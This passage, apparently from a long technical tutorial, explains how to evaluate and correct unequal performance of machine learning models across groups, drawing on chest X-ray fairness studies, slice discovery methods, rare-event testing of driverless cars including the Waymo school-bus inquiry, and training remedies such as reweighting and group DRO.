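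Annotation shift also undermines the test. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so the test labels had the same faults as the training labels. A model that copied doctors' mistakes would look accurate, and one that found disease the doctors had missed would be marked wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues see a contradiction in blaming biased labels for a model's bias while trusting labels with the same faults to measure it.

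This objection is strong, but it does not explain the result by itself. If doctors had missed disease in Black patients, a perfect model would seem to *overdiagnose* them, which is the opposite of what the study found. A perfect model would seem to underdiagnose only if the labels marked healthy people as ill.

Some of them probably do, because the software that extracted the labels from radiologists' reports made mistakes, as mentioned earlier. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a check of CheXpert's labels against radiologists' own, in which the "no finding" label had an F1 score of 0.76. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and a perfect label would score 1.)

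Suppose the software labels a fifth of healthy patients as ill and makes no other mistakes. In a group of 100 patients of whom 21 are healthy, it labels about 4 healthy patients as ill, along with the 79 who are. A perfect model would call those 4 healthy, so it would appear to underdiagnose 5% of the patients labelled ill. In a group of 100 with only 7 healthy patients, the same error rate would produce an apparent underdiagnosis rate of 1.5%. Equal label noise can therefore create a gap between groups when their disease rates differ, although the gap in this example is small.

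Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both. According to *Diagnosis*, a news report on the exchange (Lee, 2022), they accepted several of the criticisms, including those about prevalence, biased training data and the extracted labels. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that must be addressed before hospitals use such models.

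A later study by the critics' own group supports part of the original concern. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested a model that other researchers had trained on more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States. Some gaps remained after they resampled the CheXpert test images so that the racial groups had equal numbers and similar ages and disease rates. Performance, measured as sensitivity minus the false positive rate, was about 7% to 8% below the average across groups for women on "no finding" and about 11% to 12% below it for Black patients on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

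A conventional network trained only on CheXpert had smaller gaps on the same test and was more accurate overall. Since both models were tested on the same patients and labels, the foundation model must be partly responsible for its larger gaps. However, the labels were generated by software, so labeling errors could affect the size of any particular gap.

### Three fairness criteria that conflict

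The choice of error rate also affects which group seems worse off. Researchers commonly use three criteria:

- Equalised odds requires every group to have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate.
- Predictive parity requires the same precision.
- Calibration within groups requires the estimated risks to match the observed frequencies in each group separately.

Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 20% or 80%, and these risks are correct in both groups. It flags everyone with a risk of 80%, which is 500 of 1,000 patients in group A but only 100 of 1,000 in group B.

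| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 500 | 260 |
| Patients flagged | 500, of whom 400 are ill | 100, of whom 80 are ill |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 2.7% |

The model satisfies calibration and predictive parity but badly fails equalised odds. It misses 69% of the ill patients in group B, because most of them look like low-risk patients.

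The developer could match group A's sensitivity by also flagging 640 of group B's low scorers. This would find 128 more ill patients, but group B's precision would fall to 28% and its false positive rate would rise to 72%. No choice of threshold removes the conflict. If $s$ is sensitivity, $f$ the false positive rate and $p$ the share of the group who are ill, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f(1-p)}.$$

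When two groups have the same $s$ and $f$ but different $p$, the model's precision must differ between them, unless it has no false positives or finds no ill patients.

The chest X-ray study contains a real case of this. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated how often a "no finding" result was wrong. This error rate was lower for women than for men and lower for younger patients than for older ones, the reverse of the pattern in underdiagnosis rates. The researchers attribute the reversal to differences in how common disease was in each group. Ill young women were more likely than ill older men to get a "no finding" result, but that result was more likely to be correct for young women overall.

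### Why the best possible predictor can perform unequally

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, ask what performance gaps between groups would remain if a model were as good as its data allow. Their ideal predictor gives each patient the true risk for people with the same recorded features. Under every realistic difference between groups they examined, this predictor could still perform better on some groups than on others. More data with the same features would not close these gaps, because the predictor already makes the best use of those features.

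The kind of gap depends on how the groups differ. Under covariate shift, the groups have different mixes of features, but patients with the same features have the same risk whichever group they belong to, as in the two-score example. The ideal predictor is then calibrated within each group, and knowing a patient's group would not improve its predictions, but its sensitivity and other measures can still differ between groups.

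Under label shift, a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it. Suppose a scan shows a shadow in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, whatever their group. A model that flags every shadow satisfies equalised odds. But if half of group A and a tenth of group B are ill, a shadow means an 89% risk in group A and a 47% risk in group B, so a single estimate would be wrong for at least one group. A model that uses the patient's group can give both figures correctly. With a threshold of 50%, though, it would flag every shadow in group A and none in group B, so its sensitivity would be 80% in group A and zero in group B.

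A disease can also look different in different groups, which Pfohl and colleagues call presentation shift. For example, redness is harder to see on dark skin, so doctors often underestimate how severe the inflammation is. In such cases, a predictor usually needs the group, or something closely related to it such as skin tone, as an input to estimate risks correctly for everyone.

#### Selection can invalidate the comparison

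All of this assumes that the test data represent the target population. Selection on the outcome distorts the risks that a model learns. It distorts them in the same way for every group if selection depends only on the outcome, but the errors differ between groups if selection also depends on the group.

Suppose a certain X-ray pattern means a 50% risk of disease in both groups, but half of group B's ill patients never reach the hospital. The records will show a risk of 50% for group A and 33% for group B. A model that learns these figures will be perfectly calibrated for each group on a test set from the same hospital, but will underestimate group B's risk everywhere else. Disaggregated evaluation on that test set would not reveal the error. A model that correctly gave both groups 50% would score worse, because it would seem to overestimate group B's risk.

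### Weighted evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether a particular difference between groups accounts for a gap. The evaluator chooses a control variable $V$, such as age, and reweights the whole test population until it has the same mix of $V$ as group $a$. If $m$ is the model's error or score on one case, the test statistic is

$$T_a=E[m\mid A=a]-\frac{E[w_a m]}{E[w_a]},\qquad w_a=P(A=a\mid V).$$

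The first term is the group's average, and the second is the average of the reweighted population. If $T_a$ is zero, people in the group get the same results on average as people in general with the same mix of $V$.

In an example with two groups of 100 patients, 20 patients in group A and 70 in group B are over 60. The model errs on 15% of older patients and 5% of younger ones in both groups, so its error rate is 7% for group A and 12% for group B. To match group B's ages, each older patient in either group gets a weight of 70/90, the share of older patients who belong to group B, and each younger patient gets 30/110. The weighted population then has an error rate of 12%, so $T_B=0$ and age explains the whole gap.

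Now suppose the model errs on 10% of group A's older patients and 20% of group B's. Group B's error rate is 15.5% and the weighted population's is 13.9%, so $T_B$ is only about 1.6 points, although older patients in group B have twice the error rate of older patients in group A. The statistic is small because most of the older patients in the population belong to group B. An evaluator should therefore also check error rates within each age band.

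The meaning of the test depends on the control variable. If the model doesn't use group membership, controlling for all its features shows whether the outcome still depends on the group once those features are known. Controlling for the true label checks for label shift, and controlling for the model's score checks whether the same score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

In simulations where Pfohl and colleagues had set the cause of the gap, the tests mostly gave the expected answers. The researchers then compared racial and ethnic groups on two prediction tasks using American census data. When the task was predicting income, differences in the recorded features explained much of the gap in performance. Those differences explained less of the gap when the task was predicting who had public health insurance, and adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved predictions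 for nearly every group. Nobody knows the true causes of the gaps in the census data, so the census results can't confirm that the method identified them.

The method depends on several assumptions. The test data must represent the target population and have correct labels, which is what the chest X-ray dispute was about. The analyst must know enough about how the data arose to choose a sensible control variable. The groups must overlap, because weighting cannot compare older patients across groups if one group has none. The model must also fit the data well, because under covariate shift even a very poor model passes the test that controls for its features if it ignores group membership.

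### Explanations and avoidable harm

In the first age example, the test attributes group B's higher error rate entirely to age. But the model may err on 15% of older patients only because its developers collected too few of their scans. In that case the developers could fix the fault, but a company could easily use the test result to present it as a fact about old people.

Explaining a gap between groups also doesn't change what happens to patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease rates differ, because the group with more missed disease is still at a disadvantage. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* describes a recent algorithm that systematically underdiagnosed children from marginalised groups. Its developers think it failed some fairness tests because autism was so common in their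 sample. Even if they are right, the children it missed would still go without a diagnosis if a clinic relied on the algorithm alone, which the developers advise against.

In *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish a difference in a model's performance, a safety signal (a difference that could plausibly lead to preventable harm in the model's intended use) and documented harm to patients. In their view, the chest X-ray and skin studies establish differences in performance and plausibly safety signals, but do not consistently measure harm. They reasonably argue that a hospital should start a review when it sees a safety signal, without waiting for proof of its cause. Depending on the evidence, the hospital could gather more data, restrict the model's use or suspend it.

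The right remedy depends on the cause of the gap. A different threshold can reduce missed disease in a healthier group, but it can't correct labels that doctors got wrong, and new labels won't help if the problem is a clinic's poor camera. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also question using a separate threshold for each group. Staff would need to know every patient's group, thresholds based on small groups are unreliable, and equalising one kind of error across groups can widen the gap in the other.

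In the two-score example, a hospital that considers a 20% risk too high to ignore should apply that standard to both groups. It would then have to examine everyone, so the model would not help it decide whom to examine. To help the patients the model misses in group B, the developers would need another test or measurement that separates the ill low scorers from the healthy ones.

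## Finding unlabelled subgroups and rare cases

Results broken down by sex, age or ethnicity can miss a failure that depends on something else, such as whether a tube is visible on an X-ray. If no dataset records that characteristic, nobody can look up the model's accuracy for the people who have it. Performance on rare events is also hard to measure, because a test set may not contain any.

### Hidden stratification

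Hidden stratification occurs when one label covers several kinds of case and a model does much worse on some of them than its overall score suggests. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that another researcher had trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes, noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, and then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

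| Collapsed lungs in the test set | Share of cases | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | |

The overall figure mostly describes patients doctors had already treated, but a hospital would mainly want the model for the other 20%. A breakdown by sex or race would not have revealed the problem unless drains were much more common in one group.

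The subgroup on which a model fails can be large. On X-rays of arms and hands, a network that separated normal from abnormal images had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, the most common of the three abnormalities the researchers checked. Only 60% of the images showing this disease were labelled "abnormal", so faulty labels probably contributed. In a third dataset, a network found 98% of hip fractures overall but 90% of the subtle ones.

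Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, later got a better result when they tested a commercial chest X-ray model on several subgroups, including patients with and without drains. Its AUROC for simple collapsed lungs was 0.981 overall, and no subgroup was worse by the 0.05 that the researchers considered clinically important. Training the model to detect up to 124 findings may have reduced its reliance on drains.

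Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden groups. Experts can list the important kinds of case in advance and label them in the test set, but they will miss any kind they don't think of. They can also read through the errors, as the radiologist did, but a person may not notice a rare pattern. The third way is to have a computer search for clusters of errors. When the researchers tried simple clustering on the collapsed-lung cases, 17% of the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster. On the arm and hand X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known kinds of abnormality.

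### Slice discovery, step by step

The automatic search is called slice discovery, where a slice is a set of cases that share some characteristic. It has four steps:

1. Embed the test cases, representing each as a list of numbers so that similar cases have similar lists.
2. Cluster the cases by both content and error.
3. Describe what the cases in each cluster have in common.
4. Confirm the description by collecting new cases that fit it and measuring the model's accuracy on them.

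A well-known method from 2022 automates the first three steps. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, embed photographs with CLIP, the model that matches images with text. They then look for the clusters $S_j$ that maximise

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of case $i$, $y_i$ its correct label and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. If $\gamma$ is zero, only content matters. A larger $\gamma$ favours clusters in which the model makes the same kind of mistake, such as reporting a bird in photographs of empty sky.

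To describe a cluster, Domino averages the cluster's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding for its most common label. The difference represents what is unusual about the cluster. CLIP can embed text in the same way as images, so Domino searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches this difference.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known failing slice. Some slices were rare in training, some lacked a cue that usually accompanied the label, and some had wrong labels. Domino found 36% of all the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On natural images, its first-choice description was correct for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on their type. Eyuboglu and colleagues reasonably warn that such tools can give developers a false sense of security.

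The choice of embedding partly determines which failures a method can find. On natural images, CLIP's embeddings worked better than those of the model under test, though the difference was much smaller when the failure came from a misleading cue. One reason, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), is that training encourages a network to ignore details irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a scanner produced an image. If those details still cause errors, clusters based on the network's own embeddings may not separate the affected images.

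### How often a discovered group is spurious

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) use an example to explain why accuracy within a discovered cluster is misleading. Suppose a model recognises 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A search for errors may return only the 10% it gets wrong, and a developer who looks at them will conclude that the model always fails on such photographs. The photographs in the cluster do have something in common, but the cluster leaves out similar ones that the model gets right.

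Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw such false conclusions. They showed 15 computer-science students sets of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where an object-recognition model was failing. Each set came from Domino, a method called PlaneSpot, or a random sample of the model's errors. The researchers then tested the model on up to 40 photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

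| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

About a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino and half of those based on PlaneSpot were therefore wrong, although some may have identified a real gap of less than 20 points. Only Domino was significantly better than choosing errors at random. These figures cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found at least 15 matching photographs.

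Even when the photographs had a clear theme, with at least 15 of the 20 fitting a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the average for the two methods. Three students saw each set, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets that the two methods produced.

Plumb and colleagues measured false discoveries without human judgement. They drew simple images of coloured shapes and deliberately mislabelled some combinations in training, so they knew every combination the model failed on. They also planted failures in real photographs, but they could not calculate a false-discovery rate there because a model trained on photographs may have other, unknown failures.

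| Method | Planted failures found, drawn images | False discoveries, drawn images | Planted failures found, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The low false-discovery rates are probably optimistic for real use. The models failed on nearly every image in a planted group, whereas most real failures are partial. The rates also leave out tests in which a method found nothing. Most methods were worse at finding failures that depended on more features, and these failures are rarer.

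### Recent methods and tests

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to get more reliable descriptions by using a concept bottleneck model. This model first predicts named features, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the label from those features alone. CB-SLICE finds the features that most affect the model's wrong answers and clusters the errors by the model's predictions of those features.

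They compared CB-SLICE with several other methods, including *HiBug2* (2025), which searches combinations of tags such as an object's colour and pose. The table gives results for one version of the concept bottleneck model. Each figure is the share of the best-matching cluster's ten most typical cases that belong to a known failing group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Cats and dogs | Pairs of digits |
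|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 78% | 92% | 82% | 95% |
| Domino | 72% | 63% | 70% | 44% |
| GEORGE | 22% | 49% | 83% | 17% |
| HiBug2 | 20% | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| Simple clustering | 11% | 17% | 21% | 5% |

Judging a cluster by ten typical cases can make it look purer than it is. In Domino's matching clusters for Waterbirds, only 17% of all the cases belonged to the known groups, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE. The comparison also favours CB-SLICE because the relevant features, including the backgrounds in Waterbirds, had already been labelled. A method that uses those labels isn't searching for a completely unknown group, and it can't identify a cause that nobody labelled.

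Automatic descriptions can also be wrong. For one group of misclassified photographs of women, Domino's suggestions included "man". Even an accurate list of failing groups may overstate the number of separate faults, since *HiBug2* reports that fixing one group also improved results for groups that shared a tag with it.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (October 2026), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues looked for hidden groups among the test images for a model that detects enlarged hearts on X-rays. Their search divided 22,281 images into 15 groups, which they compared with 17 groups based on recorded information such as sex, race, other diagnoses and the direction of the X-ray.

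| | Recorded groups | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Range of accuracy | 80% to 95% | 61% to 92% |
| Range of sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | 8 of 17 | 11 of 15 |
| Groups with significantly different sensitivity | 6 of 17 | 7 of 15 |

The ranges are wider partly because the search used the model's own predictions to form the groups. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model labelled almost everyone ill, so its sensitivity was 98% but it correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy patients. That group is largely a list of patients the model flags, which a developer could have made without a search.

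Other groups are more informative. One with 76% accuracy included many patients with pacemakers, which the dataset's ordinary records did not list. But the researchers could not fully explain seven of the 15 groups. Two groups of patients with tubes or other devices had sensitivities of 39% and 15%, and nothing in the records accounted for the difference. A hospital could still send new patients in such a group to a radiologist, even without a name for the group.

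### Active learning when the first examples are biased

Slice discovery can only find groups that are in the test data. When the cases of interest are rare, developers often use active learning to collect more. They train a classifier on a few labelled examples, use it to choose which cases people should label next, and repeat. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to suspected groups of errors, with a person checking whether each chosen case belongs to the group.

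The first examples labelled can bias the whole search for rare cases. If 1% of comments are hateful, labelling 1,000 at random yields about ten hateful ones, so developers usually start with a keyword search, which finds only some kinds of hate speech. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tested whether active learning then finds the other kinds.

F1, the usual score for such a classifier, can hide the gap. Suppose 90 of 100 hateful comments attack one religious group and 10 attack others. A classifier that finds 85 of the 90 and none of the 10, with 10 false alarms, has an F1 of 0.87. Silcock and Löwe therefore also report recall, another name for sensitivity, for only the subgroups absent from the first examples:

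$$R_U=P(f(x)=1\mid y=1,\ g(x)\in U).$$

Here $f(x)=1$ means the classifier flags comment $x$, $y=1$ means the comment is hateful, and $g(x)\in U$ means the comment belongs to a subgroup missing from the first examples. In the invented case, $R_U$ is zero. A classifier can raise $R_U$ by flagging nearly everything, so the researchers compare it with recall for the subgroup that was present and with F1.

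In the harder test, about 1.3% of the social media comments were hate speech against a religious group. The classifier started with 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 other comments. It then received ten more batches of 100 comments, which people had already labelled. The table shows averages over 25 runs.

| How the next comments were chosen | F1 | Recall, comments about Muslims | Recall, comments about other groups |
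|---|---|---|---|
| Least like the labelled comments (DAL) | 0.16 | 53% | 55% |
| At random | 0.13 | 49% | 17% |
| Varied, but favouring uncertain cases (BADGE) | 0.12 | 22% | 10% |
| Most uncertain | 0.06 | 10% | 2% |

The best F1 score among the nine strategies tested was 0.18, and the scores of DAL and BADGE were not significantly different from it. But DAL found more than five times as much of the hate speech about groups missing from the first examples as BADGE did. Choosing the comments the classifier was least certain about worked worst. A classifier that has seen only attacks on Muslims can be confident that an attack on Jews is harmless, so the comment is never selected for labelling. DAL trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks those least like the labelled ones. Of the 101 hateful comments DAL picked, 94 were about the missing groups.

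None of these classifiers was good, since at least four in five of the comments they flagged were not hate speech against a religious group. In an easier test with news articles, almost every strategy found the missing topic, and choosing the most uncertain articles gave the best F1 (0.73, compared with 0.63 for DAL). The bias in the first examples may therefore matter most when the classifier is poor, though two datasets are too few to be sure. A developer can't calculate $R_U$ without knowing what is missing, so the measure is mainly useful for choosing a strategy on labelled data.

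### The arithmetic of rare events

If a kind of case occurs once in 10,000, the chance that a random test set of 20,000 contains none is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000}\approx e^{-2}\approx 13.5\%.$$

If a type of case occurs once in 10,000, a random sample needs about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one. One example is too few to estimate how often the model fails on that type, and collecting thirty would take about 300,000 cases. Even if the model fails on every case of that type, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points.

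By the same arithmetic, $n$ independent trials without a failure put the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at about $3/n$. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used this reasoning for driverless cars. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe would take

$$\frac{3}{1.09\times 10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

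without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires nearly 100 deaths.

Larger fleets have made the first figure easier to reach. If 2,895 cars each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in under two years. Less serious crashes are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. But developers keep changing the software, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

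A car can have a good average over all those miles and still handle a particular group of people or situation badly. In 2023, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Part of this gap may come from size, since children take up less of the picture. The first version of their paper also reported a gap of about 7.5 points between people with lighter and darker skin, though far fewer people had skin-tone labels. These research systems used only camera images, so the figures don't apply directly to cars that also have laser and radar sensors.

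### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around such a bus. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the affected cars' software on 17 November, and it filed a recall on 10 December.

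On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software update was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents counted in the first investigation happened after 17 November 2025. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* (2026) reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's entry on the new inquiry.

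These counts don't show whether the update reduced the rate of violations. The first investigation began about a month before the update was complete, so most of the period it covered came afterwards. To calculate a rate, the regulator would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, which is mildly encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car can illegally pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. The new inquiry has not reached a finding.

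Self-driving cars rarely encounter stopped school buses, but these encounters are easy to foresee. A company can therefore test for them deliberately instead of waiting for enough of them to turn up in ordinary driving.

### Scenario tests, simulation and importance sampling

In a scenario test, engineers set up a particular situation, often on a closed track, and check what the car does. They can repeat it with a different approach angle, weather or bus position. The main weakness is that someone has to think of the situation and define success. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect that could cause cars to pass buses after slowing or stopping. A test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a success.

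Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of variations, including ones that would be dangerous on a road. Engineers can replay a recorded encounter and change the timing or add a child behind the bus. But the results depend on how well the simulator imitates sensors and people. If simulated children never turn back for a dropped bag, no number of runs will show how the car responds to a child who does.

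Simulating ordinary traffic would still waste most of the runs on uneventful trips. Importance sampling makes the rare condition common in the simulation and then corrects for this with the same kind of weight that earlier corrected a biased sample. If $p(x)$ is the probability of trip $x$ on real roads and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulation, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i),$$

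where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the car fails on trip $i$ and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the driverless car crashes in 5% of these cases. That is five crashes per million trips, so ordinary simulation would need 20 million trips to produce 100 crashes. If engineers instead put a dangerous cut-in into half of the simulated trips, 4,000 trips are enough, because about 100 of the 2,000 trips with a cut-in end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is $100\times 0.0002/4{,}000$, which is again five per million.

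The estimate depends on the figure of one in 10,000 being accurate. If dangerous cut-ins happen on one trip in 2,000, the true rate is five times as high. The method can also miss failures that the engineers did not expect. If the car also crashes on one ordinary trip in 100,000 because of an unrelated fault, the true rate is about 15 per million, but there is a 98% chance that none of the 2,000 ordinary simulated trips shows the fault. The engineers would probably still report five per million, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

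## Training and correcting models for the worst-served groups

A developer who finds that a model serves one group badly can change the mix of training data, the training objective, part of the finished model or how people use its scores. Most of these repairs require group labels for at least a small part of the data.

### Resampling and reweighting

The simplest repairs give small groups more influence in training. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested two in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Subsampling discards random examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, where a group is a combination of bird and background, this keeps 56 pictures from each of four groups, or 224 out of 4,795. Reweighting keeps all the pictures but draws those from small groups more often, so that each group supplies an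 equal share of the training examples on average. Unlike the earlier weighting for selection, neither method is designed to match the target population.

The researchers used four benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA (hair colour), CivilComments (toxic comments) and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% with standard training, 78.4% with reweighting and 78.8% with subsampling. A more complicated method, group distributionally robust optimisation, reached 80.5%.

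Reweighting can stop working if training goes on too long. A large network eventually fits every training example, so every loss is close to zero and weighting it changes almost nothing. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models trained without early stopping or a strong penalty on complexity, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting but only 1.5 for subsampling.

Subsampling wastes data when the misleading cue is uncommon. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, but only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain such a word. Balancing the six groups to remove this cue discards more than 95% of the data. Subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for group distributionally robust optimisation.

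Both methods also distort predicted probabilities if they change how common each label is, just as selection on the outcome does. Giving sick patients nine times their normal weight turns a true risk of 10% into a prediction of 50%. In 2022, Ruben van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that balancing the labels made medical risk models badly overestimate risk without improving their AUROC. Lowering the decision threshold gave similar sensitivity without causing this overestimation.

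### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for large networks, minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_q\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_g$ is group $g$'s average training loss, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two forms are equal because the weighted sum is largest when the worst group has all the weight. In practice the algorithm shifts weight gradually, which makes training more stable. Each update has three steps:

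1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal chances, and draw one of its examples.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on that example, then divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Change the parameters by $-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$, a step that reduces the loss on that example and is larger when the group has more weight.

The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ set how fast the group weights and the model's parameters change. Suppose groups A and B each have a weight of 0.5, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the algorithm draws an example from group B with a loss of 2. Group B's weight becomes $0.5\times e^{0.2}=0.611$, so the two weights add up to 1.111. Dividing each weight by this sum gives 0.55 for group B and 0.45 for group A. If the slope of the loss for one parameter is 3 and $\eta_\theta$ is 0.01, that parameter falls by $0.01\times0.55\times3=0.0165$.

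If the loss stayed at 0.2 on group A's examples and at 2 on group B's, twenty draws from each group would raise group B's weight to about 97%. Normally, group B's loss would fall as its weight rose, and the weights would settle.

Minimising the higher group error rate can give a different result from balancing. The earlier blood test with a shared cut-off might be noisier in group B, so that even the best cut-off for that group has an error rate of 8% instead of 5%. Equal weights would then give a cut-off of 55, with error rates of 6.25% for group A and 9.25% for group B. Minimising the higher error rate would give a cut-off of 58 and an error rate of 8.2% for both groups, which is about 1 percentage point lower for group B and 2 higher for group A.

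When a model's loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some fixed set of group weights gives the same answer as group DRO, though finding those weights requires solving the same problem. This equivalence can fail when the loss is not convex, as with neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example in which group DRO has a worst-group loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

### Overfitting to a few minority examples

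Like reweighting, group DRO makes little difference when a network can fit nearly all its training data. With ordinary settings, Sagawa and colleagues' networks fitted the CelebA training pictures almost perfectly, and worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. A strong penalty on complexity stops a network from fitting every example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With this penalty, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell to 37.8% with standard training.

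Even then, a network can fit a small group's training examples much better than new ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's number of examples and $C$ is a tuned constant. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

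### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that a network trained in the standard way often learns the features it needs but gives them too little weight in the final prediction. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network could recognise the birds when the backgrounds didn't mislead it.

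In deep feature reweighting, the developer trains the network in the standard way and then discards only its last layer. The developer fits a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, preferably examples the network has not trained on. Fitting the new layer takes minutes and requires tuning only one setting.

Retraining only the last layer fails if the earlier layers never learned the useful features. Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of this when they paired photographs of cars and trucks with handwritten digits that always matched the label. The digits were so much easier to learn that retraining could recover only part of the information about the vehicles. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that the method can help the worst group in medical data, but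 that the retrained models still respond to misleading cues.

### Upweighting an earlier model's mistakes

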